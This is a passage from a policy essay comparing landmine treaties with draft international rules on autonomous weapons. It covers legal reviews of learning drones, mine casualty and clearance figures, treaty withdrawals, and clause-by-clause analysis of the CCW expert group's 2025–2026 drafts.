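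Lawyers disagree about how closely to watch for such changes. Buchan thinks that a modified weapon counts as new only after a material change, so states don't have to review AI weapons continuously. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not be a material change, but altering software that only guards a state's own networks so that it pursues attackers into theirs would be. Australia's official guide extends legal review across an autonomous weapon's whole life, including its time in service. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* describes three stages for such a process: advising the designers, deciding before use whether the weapon is lawful, and monitoring whether it remains lawful during a conflict.

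The two positions are closer than they look. Engineers who retrain a model know they have changed it and can tell the lawyers. When a model changes itself in the field, nobody reports the change, and an army can find out whether it was material only by monitoring. If armies used weapons that learn, Buchan's rule would therefore need something close to Australia's monitoring.

For ordinary updates, the most sensible test is whether the change could alter what the weapon strikes. The ICRC takes a similar view, requiring a new review when a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how the system selects or engages targets. Retraining the recognition model should trigger a review, as should lowering the threshold for a match or adding a new type of target or a new sensor. A stronger battery would not change what the software recognises, but if it let the drone search for six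 hours instead of half an hour, lawyers would need to revisit any approval that depended on short flights.

The tyres on the tanks are a harder case. Under US Army rules, a legal opinion lapses when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects. An officer could argue that the drone is meant to find tanks both before and after the update. McKee and Colclough leave open when such retraining needs a new review.

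The camouflage results suggest that it usually should, at least in a short form. Adding AI-painted camouflage to the training pictures raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles by 13 points, but the score for multi-spectral covers fell from 75.4 to 70.9. That drop may be due to chance, since results varied between runs. The version that did best on multi-spectral covers, at 79.8, did worse overall than the one trained with AI-painted camouflage. Engineers who retrain a model to fix one weakness can create another, and they can miss it if they check only the average score.

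In a short review, reviewers could run the new model on a fixed set of pictures that includes civilian vehicles, people surrendering and wounded soldiers, then have a lawyer examine every case where the answer changed. They should compare the new model with the last version that passed a full review. If they compared each update only with the one before, twenty small changes could add up to a different weapon without any of them seeming material.

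McKee and Colclough want reviews to happen closer to the front. They suggest letting unit lawyers make a first assessment, letting commanders in a theatre of war approve changes to a system that headquarters has already reviewed, or setting up a board to fast-track urgent cases. Letting commanders approve changes fits frozen models fairly well, if headquarters also sets the tests. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI weapons, or be able to reach someone who does.

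Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons at all, although more than 170 are parties to Additional Protocol I, which requires such reviews. A rule that depends on repeated reviews would have little effect in countries that don't carry out even an initial one.

Reviewers must also decide how to treat a selective drone that has a setting to attack everyone. An ICRC guide explains that a review must cover a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If the manufacturer built in the setting, or the army trains soldiers to use it, attacking everyone is an expected use, and reviewers should judge the drone in that mode too. If soldiers add the setting themselves, they have changed what the weapon strikes, and the original approval should no longer cover it.

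### A simple drone and a learning one

The comparison with mines holds best for a simple drone set to attack everything. Even if its software is a neural network, the user doesn't need to predict how it will distinguish between people, because it doesn't distinguish between them. In bad weather, it may miss someone or mistake an object for a person. For legal purposes, the user should still assume that it will attack any person it finds, just as a minelayer assumes that a mine will explode under anyone heavy enough. The user doesn't know who will be there, a problem mine law has long dealt with. Because the drone can also search for people and pursue them, there is reason to set stricter limits on where armies may use it.

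The landmine comparison fits a selective drone with a frozen model less well. Like a minelayer, the drone's user needs limits on time and place, but also needs evidence of how the model performs in the mission's conditions. The mine protocols set no standards for recognising targets, and even the cluster munitions ban, which has a sensor requirement, specifies no test for it.

The comparison with landmines fails for a selective weapon that learns after activation. A minelayer knows what will set off a mine, even after losing the map of the minefield, but the user of a learning weapon can't be sure what it will treat as a target by the end of its flight. A time limit and a boundary are still worth having, because they give the model less time to change and limit whom the weapon can reach, but they don't remove that uncertainty.

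## What the mine treaties achieved and why they were possible

Even for a drone set to attack everyone, mine law is a good model only if it worked for mines, and its record is mixed. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured more people in 2025 than in any of the previous four years, and five European countries have left the treaty.

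### Casualties and their causes

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty, publishes a yearly count of casualties. The count covers anti-vehicle mines, home-made mines and unexploded shells as well as factory-made anti-personnel mines. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) shows that the total fell from 7,093 in 2020 to 5,544 in 2021 and 4,709 in 2022, then rose again. The next edition recorded 6,929 casualties for 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of these people died.

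| Year | All casualties | Myanmar | Syria | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,709 | 545 | 834 | 3,330 |
| 2023 | 5,757 | 1,003 | 933 | 3,821 |
| 2024 | 6,279 | 2,029 | 1,015 | 3,235 |
| 2025 | 6,929 | 1,891 | 1,602 | 3,436 |

Myanmar and Syria account for about 95 per cent of the rise since 2022, and neither has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, the army and the militias fighting it both lay mines. In Syria, people returning home after the Assad government fell in December 2024 came across explosives left from years of war. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the treaty has stopped working among its members.

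The longer record does not prove the treaty succeeded either. The campaign recorded 165,724 casualties from 1999 to 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2024 was close to average. If the treaty had steadily reduced casualties, recent totals should be well below that average. Better recording may hide part of a real decline in casualties, but wars seem to affect the yearly total more than the treaty does.

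Much of the harm also comes from weapons that governments did not make. Home-made mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, a third of the total. They are the main cause of casualties in Nigeria, Mali and Burkina Faso, which are all members of the treaty, but armed groups cannot join it. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, up from 439 in 2020. The two governments that used anti-personnel mines most in this period, Russia's and Myanmar's, are outside the treaty.

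Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties recorded for 2025, and 90 per cent of those in 2024 whose status was known. The true civilian shares were probably lower. The campaign recorded 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, and the United Nations human rights office counted 283 in its reporting on civilians. Two large armies were fighting there across heavily mined ground, so most of the wounded soldiers must be missing from the campaign's count.

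### Stockpiles, land and restraint

The clearest achievement of the mine treaties is the destruction of stockpiles, because a destroyed mine cannot hurt anyone in a later war. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states have destroyed 55 million mines. Nobody can tell how many of these would have been laid, and many belonged to countries at peace. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines of 2008 and 2010 and still hold stocks.

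Clearing land has been slower. Members released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspected land in 2024, but 80 per cent of it through non-technical survey, in which staff study records and interview residents to identify ground that holds no mines. By late 2025, 31 members had finished clearing their territory, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). The members had hoped to all finish by 2025, but 26 of the 32 countries with a current deadline have been clearing mines for 20 years or more. The area cleared or released fell in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British demining charity.

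Treaty membership seems to help. At least 57 countries and territories had anti-personnel mines in 2025, and 32 of them were members with a duty to clear them. Yet 95 per cent of the land cleared that year was in member countries, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). War must explain part of the gap, because nobody can clear much land in Myanmar while both sides are still mining it, and donors' money also matters.

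For drones, whether the treaty stopped armies from using mines matters more than what it did about leftover ones. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, wrote that it had almost completely halted the use, production and trade of anti-personnel mines, and cited research finding that even non-members largely complied. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has since undone much of that. Still, few member governments have been accused of recent use. The campaign found that Ukraine had used the mines but could not establish the scale, and Thailand accuses Cambodia of using them, which Cambodia denies.

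### The 1996 limits in practice

There is less evidence on whether armies obey Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement that restricts mines without banning them. The campaign's researchers monitor the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and the protocol gives no one the right to inspect.

Lewis argued in 2015 that states outside the ban generally complied with the protocol. Russia, a party to the protocol, is now a large counterexample. Since February 2022 its forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine, in what the campaign calls the most widespread use in decades. Fighting keeps researchers away from the front, so they cannot check field by field whether Russian forces have kept the records and put up the fences that the protocol requires. But with so much ground contaminated, either Russia has broken many of the rules or the rules permit a great deal of harm.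 Both possibilities weaken the case for copying the rules for drones.

The protocol's failure rates for self-destructing mines are just as hard to check. Trossen's count of more than 1,900 unexploded scatterable mines around one airbase in Kuwait dates from the Gulf War, before states agreed on those rates. All of those mines had to be dealt with, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number scattered. If an army had scattered 19,000 there, about a tenth would have failed to self-destruct, which is the limit the protocol later set. If it had scattered fewer, the failure rate would have exceeded that limit. The count also doesn't show how many mines could still explode, so it can't be checked against the stricter limit of one in a thousand, which covers only those mines.

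### Five countries leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They argued that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan on 1 April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

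Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will start producing anti-personnel mines. A country that leaves the ban but remains a party to the 1996 protocol must still follow its rules on fencing, records and self-destruction.

Some of these countries' generals had recently seen no need to leave the treaty. Latvia's armed forces advised against it in January 2024. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said mines were only a small addition to other obstacles, did not work well against mechanised infantry, and would take many people to watch around the clock in peacetime. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without withdrawing. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not see the mines as a critical capability. The governments may have since learned something they have kept secret, and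 Finland has not published its review. They may also have wanted to send Russia a signal.

The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, answered in June 2025 that the treaty had reduced civilian casualties, and called the idea of "safe" mines a fallacy. On military usefulness, the campaign for the ban, which the ICRC had joined, relied in the 1990s on studies that found the mines had little offensive value and a negligible effect on the outcome of conflicts. A small country that wants mines to slow down an invader doesn't need them to have offensive value. But it would have little reason to want them if their effect on the outcome were also negligible in a war like the one in Ukraine.

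Ukraine instead notified the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation until its war with Russia ends. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a member at war cannot withdraw. Ukraine relies on the general law of treaties, which sometimes excuses a state after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argues that it joined the ban trusting the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that the treaty forbids these mines "under any circumstances", so its members foresaw war. This seems the stronger argument, because if an invasion released a member from the ban, the ban would lapse whenever a member most wanted the mines.

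The United States never joined the treaty, but for three decades it moved towards the ban. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and in June 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer them or help anyone else do what the treaty prohibits, except on the Korean Peninsula. In November and December 2024, it announced transfers to Ukraine without disclosing the number or type of mines. Trossen notes that in 2025 the government revoked an earlier policy and restored some authority to use the mines.

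### Failure under threat, or a ban that held

Critics of the ban can argue that countries give up a weapon only while they don't expect to need it, and that their promises are worth little. Six European members of NATO have a land border with Russia, and all except Norway have left the treaty. Ukraine, which Russia invaded, claims to have suspended it. In October 2024 Finland joined its Nordic neighbours in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty, but six months later its government was preparing to leave.

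Defenders of the treaty can answer that no country withdrew in its first 26 years. It still has 162 members, the same number Watts counted in 2015, because new members such as Lebanon have replaced those that left. At least 22 members criticised the withdrawals. Norway borders Russia and decided to stay, which shows that such a border does not by itself force a country to leave.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons have more reason to worry about where the mine ban lacks members than to take comfort from how many it has. The armies most interested in drones that attack on their own are fighting now or expect to fight soon, most obviously those of Ukraine and Russia. A ban might still restrain the many countries at peace, including those whose companies could supply the weapons, but it would be weakest on the front lines where armies would use them.

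### How willing states got round a veto

Both mine protocols belong to the CCW, a 1980 convention whose parties traditionally decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. When the parties reviewed the mine rules in 1995 and 1996, the United States, Russia and China led the talks. Campaigners could lobby diplomats and address the preparatory meetings, but they could attend and speak at the main conference only as members of a government's delegation. The talks produced Amended Protocol II, which restricts mines but does not ban them.

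Disappointed governments and campaigners then sought a ban elsewhere. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched separate negotiations in 1996. No state had a veto, because states could adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority. Only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights, while other states and campaigners could observe. China, India and Russia stayed away, and the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. The treaty was ready for signature fourteen months after the launch.

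The organisers got a clear ban quickly by letting only supporters vote, but several of the largest military powers had no part in it and never joined. This approach also worked because the campaign had already won over many governments. Belgium had adopted a national ban, other countries had taken their own measures, and broad agreement on a ban had emerged by the time the talks left the CCW.

Campaigners had spent years getting that far. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and more than a thousand eventually joined. The ICRC and human rights groups collected evidence from field hospitals showing how many people mines were injuring and in how many countries. Photographs showed individual victims, Princess Diana drew attention to them, and the campaign published lists of the governments that opposed a ban.

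### Three campaigns compared

Rosert and Sauer, two German political scientists, asked whether the campaign against autonomous weapons could succeed in the same way. They drew on research into how new international norms arise to list the ways campaigns describe a problem, whom they recruit and pressure, and where they seek a decision. They then compared the autonomous weapons campaign with those against anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers, both of which had won bans.

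The 1995 ban on blinding lasers drew less public attention. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea in 1986, and from 1989 to 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the technology, the injuries and the law. The United States first opposed a ban but later led support for it, and the CCW's parties agreed by consensus. Most people had never heard of the weapon, but they could easily imagine going blind. Governments disagreed over whether to prohibit blinding as a method of war or only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and they adopted the second, narrower option, which the United States favored. The ICRC's proposal to cover autonomous weapons "designed or used" against people would raise much the same dispute.

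Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign against autonomous weapons resembled the two successful campaigns in how it recruited allies and lobbied governments. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. They thought it had copied the mine campaign too closely in other respects. Only 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban at the time, and no influential government was leading the effort. They judged this too little support to move the talks outside the CCW. The slogan "killer robots" attracted attention but made the weapons sound like science fiction, which helped governments that wanted to wait.

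Their main criticism is of the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. That argument worked against mines, which cannot tell a soldier from a child. But if software improves, it may become obsolete for autonomous weapons, which would weaken the case for a ban. They would base the case on human dignity instead, because that objection would still apply however good the sensors became. They would also replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote, which they say the convention does not rule out.

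The paper acknowledges that its comparison cannot show which parts of a campaign matter most or which combination is enough. Both of its finished cases succeeded. Without a failed campaign for comparison, it is hard to know whether they succeeded because of these strategies or because governments did not much want the weapons.

Their advice on indiscriminate effects is right for a drone that selects its targets well but not for a target-agnostic one, because better recognition makes no difference when the user has told the weapon to attack everybody. The legal case also does not depend entirely on telling soldiers from civilians. The ICRC's objection about wounded and surrendering soldiers would remain even if software recognised every enemy uniform. Campaigners who gave up legal arguments for ethical ones would lose their best argument against the simplest of these drones.

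The argument from dignity is least persuasive where a machine would save many lives. Rosert and Sauer can cite polls in which growing majorities opposed autonomous weapons, mainly because people felt these weapons crossed a moral line, but the campaign itself published those results. A duty of human control is also vaguer than a ban on an object, so governments could agree to it but interpret it differently.

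Majority voting would let states adopt a text that Russia or the United States opposed, but neither country would have to join the resulting protocol. The outcome might be much like the Mine Ban Treaty, a strong rule that several of the most important military powers have not accepted. The states that did join would still have a clear standard, and a government trying to weaken the text could no longer block it for everyone else.

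### Why mines were easier to ban

Mines injure people in a recognisable way. Readers could tell from a photograph of a child with a missing leg what weapon had done it, while a drone's explosive charge leaves much the same wounds whether a pilot or software chose the target. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 gave opponents of autonomous weapons named victims, but investigators had to examine wreckage and code before they could say that software had selected the target. States agreed to the laser ban without many victims, but they could picture the injury in advance, and autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury to picture.

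Mines are also simple objects, but even some of them are hard to classify. Russia's MOB mine sprays fragments in one direction, and soldiers can either detonate it themselves or fit a fuse that a passer-by sets off. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the mine only when it has that fuse, and an investigator who finds one can often see which fuse it had. Two drones that look identical, one waiting for a pilot's approval and the other attacking on its own, may differ only in a line of code or a mission setting. Rosert and Sauer conclude that autonomy is a function that an army can add to almost any weapon, so autonomous weapons don't form a clear category. The ICRC's narrower proposal avoids some of this trouble because it is based on what the weapon attacks, but an outsider still cannot see a target profile.

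The limited military value of mines also helped make the treaties possible, though it was less obvious in advance than people now tend to assume. Before the campaign, most armies regarded anti-personnel mines as effective and indispensable. Campaigners had to persuade them otherwise, which was easier because other weapons could do much of the same work. Kalniņš used this argument in 2024, saying that Latvia had modern weapons far more efficient than mines. The argument will be harder to make about autonomous drones, because they keep working when the enemy jams their radio links and they need fewer pilots. Armies may even come to see these drones as a replacement for the mines they gave up.

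### What inspectors could check

The Mine Ban Treaty has never depended on routine inspections. Members report on their stockpiles and minefields, and the campaign compares those reports with news, photographs and information from researchers in the field. The campaign says this work is neither technical verification nor a formal inspection regime. The system has worked fairly well because mines are physical evidence. For example, markings on mines found in Ukraine show that Russia made some of them as recently as 2021.

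The dispute between Thailand and Cambodia shows that such evidence can identify a mine and its approximate age without publicly establishing who laid it. After a mine injured three Thai soldiers on 16 July 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of having laid new PMN-2 mines along the border. A British-based expert who studied pictures of mines found there judged that they had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Cambodia answered that the mines were old and that nobody independent had investigated. Thailand requested clarification through the UN Secretary-General under the treaty, and Cambodia replied that October. More than a year later, the campaign's 2026 report still attributed mine use in the border area to unconfirmed actors.

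Inspectors could usually learn less from a drone than from a mine. They could test the battery and the warhead, and check whether a model has an antenna for an operator's signal. But they could not simply count prohibited drones in a warehouse as they can count mines.

States could instead deposit a copy of each approved version of the software with an inspectorate, which would test it on pictures of civilians and of wounded and surrendering soldiers. After a suspicious strike, investigators could compare that copy with any software they recovered from the drone's wreckage. But few armies would hand over software that an enemy could study to learn how to hide from it. An army could also encrypt the copy on the drone, and the explosion might destroy it. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the user had left the setting for attacking everyone switched off.

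The mission log would have to record that setting and be stored where the user could not alter it. Inspectors could also read training manuals and orders to see whether soldiers learn to use the setting, and look for patterns across many strikes. If an army's drones repeatedly hit farmers, medics and soldiers in the same area, inspectors would suspect a target-agnostic setting even without seeing the code. But they would have only the army's word that its logs were complete.

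## What the draft rules on autonomous weapons take from mine law

Governments have not yet begun negotiating inspections for autonomous weapons. From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "elements of an instrument". The elements are not binding, but states could later turn them into a treaty protocol or a political declaration. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft, the "rolling text", which became the core of the final report the group adopted in September 2026.

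The draft rules on autonomous weapons borrow some of the mine treaties' wording and several of their techniques, but none of their numerical requirements. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, still had several clauses that states later removed. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January at which Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, presented the text's changes to observers.

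### The December draft, clause by clause

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. Amended Protocol II uses almost the same words to ban mines that cause superfluous injury. Another clause prohibits making civilians the object of attack. It most closely follows the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, though Amended Protocol II has a similar rule. These clauses repeat law that already applies to every weapon. They would do little about target-agnostic drones, because a commander could argue that such a drone has a lawful use wherever there are no civilians.

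The draft also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires in the circumstances. The closest mine rule is the one-hour limit that states set for drifting mines in 1907. A captain could check compliance with a clock, whereas the draft leaves users to judge whether they have anticipated the effects well enough. The same drone could be legal over an empty ridge but illegal over a village. On much of a front line, its legality would depend on whether one used the American or the ICRC view of what counts as an attack.

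Another clause would require states to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep only the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures. The list of forbidden acts resembles the Mine Ban Treaty's, and the exemption is close to one in the Convention on Cluster Munitions. But the Mine Ban Treaty's list applies to an object that anyone can examine, while the draft's applies only to weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and no government is likely to put its own weapons in that category.

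The draft then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Most of the limits it borrows from the 1996 approach are in this list, so they are weaker than Amended Protocol II's, which are obligations.

One measure is to limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Each has a relative in mine law:

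- The limit on duration corresponds to Amended Protocol II's 30 days for most scattered anti-personnel mines.
- The limit on area corresponds to its rules on marked perimeters and on treating a whole town as one target.
- The limit on target types is a looser version of the line between mines set off by people and mines set off by vehicles.
- A mine explodes only once, so mine law never needed a limit on engagements. The nearest equivalent is the rule that an exempt cluster munition must carry fewer than ten submunitions.

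The experts had already agreed on much of this in their 2023 report, which called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Neither the 2023 wording nor the December draft sets a number for any of these limits. A commander who allowed a group of drones to attack people and vehicles across a whole district for a month, with at most 500 strikes, would have set all four limits. The only check would be the more general requirement that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.

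The draft also says states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. This comes from the rules on scattered mines, but Amended Protocol II requires those mines to have two mechanisms, with a combined failure rate of one in a thousand. Under the draft, a radio command that an enemy can jam could be enough by itself, and only drones with no communication link would need a built-in mechanism.

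Another measure would keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects". The perimeter adds little to the limit on geographical scope. The ICRC understands "military objects" to mean objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The restriction to military objects goes further than anything in the mine protocols, which let a soldier mine a hill because of its location and permit anti-vehicle mines that a bus can set off. Read literally, the phrase would also rule out attacks on people, because soldiers are not objects.

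The draft's measure on learning has no equivalent in mine law. Under this measure, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from extending its own search area or adding lorries to a list of tanks, but it may not stop the drone's recognition software from changing. If a drone has orders to attack tanks and learns in flight to classify some tractors as tanks, its orders have not changed, and a government could argue that its mission parameters have not changed either. Negotiators could close this gap by mentioning the recognition software in the measure as well.

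On enforcement, the draft copies Amended Protocol II almost exactly. States must take "all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. The protocol also requires penal sanctions for some of the worst violations. The draft does not, but it does require states to ensure individual accountability and to have internal procedures for investigating incidents.

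The draft leaves out some of mine law's most practical rules. It includes no duty to record where an army used the weapons, to warn civilians, to clear up afterwards or to help victims. If a quadcopter crashed and its neutralisation mechanism failed, the rules would not make anyone specifically responsible for the live warhead.

### Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A mine needs no operator after activation, and the wording does not require artificial intelligence. Chile made that point on 31 August 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

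Whether a mine meets the description depends on what "identify" means. Norway told the meeting it had made a big concession by accepting identification as a requirement alongside selection and engagement, instead of as an alternative to them. A pressure plate doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense of the word, but a mine does meet the description if comparing a weight with a threshold counts as identification.

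Target-agnostic drones raise a milder version of the same problem, since their software can recognize a person but cannot tell whether that person is a soldier. South Africa wanted the definition to cover only systems that can "positively identify" a target, hoping to make accountability clearer. Norway replied that systems unable to do so are even more concerning and should be covered. Norway was right, since South Africa's wording might have exempted the drones near Bakhmut because they could not tell whom they were attacking.

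China argued that the definition should exclude long-established technologies and conventional weapons that international law already regulates. Mines fall into both categories. The group's mandate also refers to "emerging technologies", and pressure-plate mines are not an emerging technology.

The December draft allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. By the end of August, according to Pakistan and Sweden, the wording also allowed for later inclusions. Whoever negotiates the instrument can therefore still decide whether it covers mines.

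If the draft rules covered mines, a binding version could set the first time limit for hand-laid anti-vehicle mines, since Amended Protocol II sets none. If states also banned autonomous weapons that target people, they would be banning anti-personnel mines a second time, in a treaty meant to include the big powers that refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty. Those powers, and the five states that have just left the Mine Ban Treaty, would have a strong reason to reject the whole instrument. Supporters of a ban on drones that target people may therefore do better to leave mines out of it.

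Excluding mines, as the Convention on Cluster Munitions does, would leave them under the treaties that already cover them. But if the exclusion copied Amended Protocol II's definition of a mine, it might also exclude a drone that lands and waits, and a government could then choose whichever rules suited it. Limiting the exclusion to munitions that cannot move once placed would avoid this.

### Capability and choice of target

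The draft's definition of autonomous weapons became broader in some ways and narrower in others during 2026. Israel and India wanted it to cover weapons "designed to" select and attack targets, and Israel pointed out that existing CCW protocols define weapons by their design. Switzerland objected that this wording would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose, and Norway added that design intent is hard to prove. In den Bosch was also reluctant, and said he was not fond of the protocol that used that wording.

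On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, he put an agreed understanding on record. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern the definition, and neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. This departs from the mine treaties, which define anti-personnel mines by their design. A drone with both a selective and a target-agnostic setting falls under the definition whichever setting its maker advertises.

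A new sentence narrowed the draft's scope by excluding any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Turkey insisted on keeping it. The ICRC and Pakistan feared that a government might call "tanks" a specific group and thereby exclude a weapon that selects on its own which tanks to hit. Pakistan said that a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area was the "paradigm case" of what the group drafting the rules was supposed to address.

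In den Bosch answered most of that worry in a statement on 4 September. A specific group is one the personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, that does not take the system outside the definition. But this is only an explanation that the chair read into the record, and a government that later disagrees will argue from the text.

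Brazil raised a different problem, which the statement did not address. A munition may have a specific target but search for it for hours or days, and the situation around the target may change in that time. Brazil proposed excluding a system from the definition only if people also determined the time and circumstances of the strike. Switzerland supported this, and Norway and Peru showed interest. Without such a condition, the definition does not account for the passage of time that makes mines hard to use lawfully.

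Some governments also wanted the definition to mention killing. Russia proposed adding "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". The Russian wording would have excluded weapons that only destroy equipment. Norway objected that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was covered until after it had been fired. The December draft stated that using a system only to injure people or damage objects does not exclude it from the definition, and in den Bosch's recorded understanding kept that approach.

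### What states removed in 2026

UNODA lists a new rolling text from 5 June, a draft report from 7 July and a revised draft from 3 September, followed by the final report. Clauses disappeared at several stages.

The July draft no longer contained the restriction to military objects. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to that draft, gives the example of a bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Without the restriction, an army that can satisfy the general rules can set an autonomous weapon to attack buses.

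On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed the clause on manufacturing, stockpiling and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands. The clause was weak, but it was the only one that dealt with stockpiles, and destroying stockpiles is the Mine Ban Treaty's clearest achievement.

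The same revision kept the limits on targets, time, area and engagements. In den Bosch appears to have split that measure in two, putting the duty to anticipate and control the effects first, on its own, and the list of limits after it. He said some delegations thought the duty was the important part, but the limits remained essential for many others.

The ban on a system changing its own mission seems to have been dropped in the last hours of the talks. Turkey had argued earlier in the week that a weapon under jamming or cyberattack needs some autonomy to complete its mission. On the evening of 4 September, it was still explaining that it understood the paragraph containing the ban to let a weapon navigate or protect itself within parameters a person had authorised. But the following week France said the adopted report left out limits on a system's modification of its mission parameters,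 legal reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing, and how accountability would work in practice. France's remarks are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The United States confirmed that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modified systems. Both losses concern weapons that change. Mine law offers the least help on that subject, so an instrument based on the September text alone would be weakest where it most needed to go beyond mine law.

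Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted from the report and that a few delegations had made far-reaching changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and of ethical considerations. Still, France said the report kept the basic combination of prohibitions and regulations, and Italy noted that it recognises human judgement and control, "exercised directly or indirectly". Turkey stated for the record that these words do not require constant direct control or create a new legal standard.

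The group agreed by consensus while the clock was officially stopped on Friday 4 September. That may be why *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dated the agreement to Saturday.

### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would restore the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. The other would prohibit autonomous weapons that people set off, and its central phrase comes from the Mine Ban Treaty.

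| | Mine Ban Treaty | ICRC's proposed prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the weapon | "presence, proximity or contact of a person" | "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or a target profile that otherwise represents people |
| Design or use | Designed to be set off this way | Designed or used to be set off this way |
| Forbidden acts | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, transfer, and helping others with any of these | Development and use |
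| Tampering | An anti-handling device alone does not bring an anti-vehicle mine within the ban | No exemption |

The prohibition covers both design and use. It also refers to target profiles, so it would apply to weapons that do not sense a body. For example, a drone that homes in on the signal of someone's mobile phone is arguably set off by the phone, but the signal is used to represent the phone's owner.

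In other ways the ICRC's prohibition is narrower than the Mine Ban Treaty. It does not mention production, stockpiling or transfer, so a state could buy such weapons from another and store them without clearly breaking it. The phrase "develop and use" is also loose, since a government might claim that it only used a weapon somebody else developed. Negotiators could easily fix this by replacing "and" with "or".

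The two additions depend on each other. A drone set to attack every vehicle has a profile that represents vehicles, so the prohibition on targeting people would not stop it from striking a family car, but the restriction to military objectives by nature would. However, the ICRC wants to put that restriction in the list of measures for human control, and the December version of that list began with "should". If negotiators keep that word, the restriction would be only a recommendation.

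The ICRC's August paper also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. On 31 August Sri Lanka called for an unconditional ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. The Holy See wanted to go further and also prohibit autonomous weapons whose use could be expected to cause any incidental civilian deaths. That rule would forbid attacks that the proportionality rule now permits. Norway noted that many states advocate an outright ban on systems that target people, but said this was not the only option.

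### Three weapons under each version

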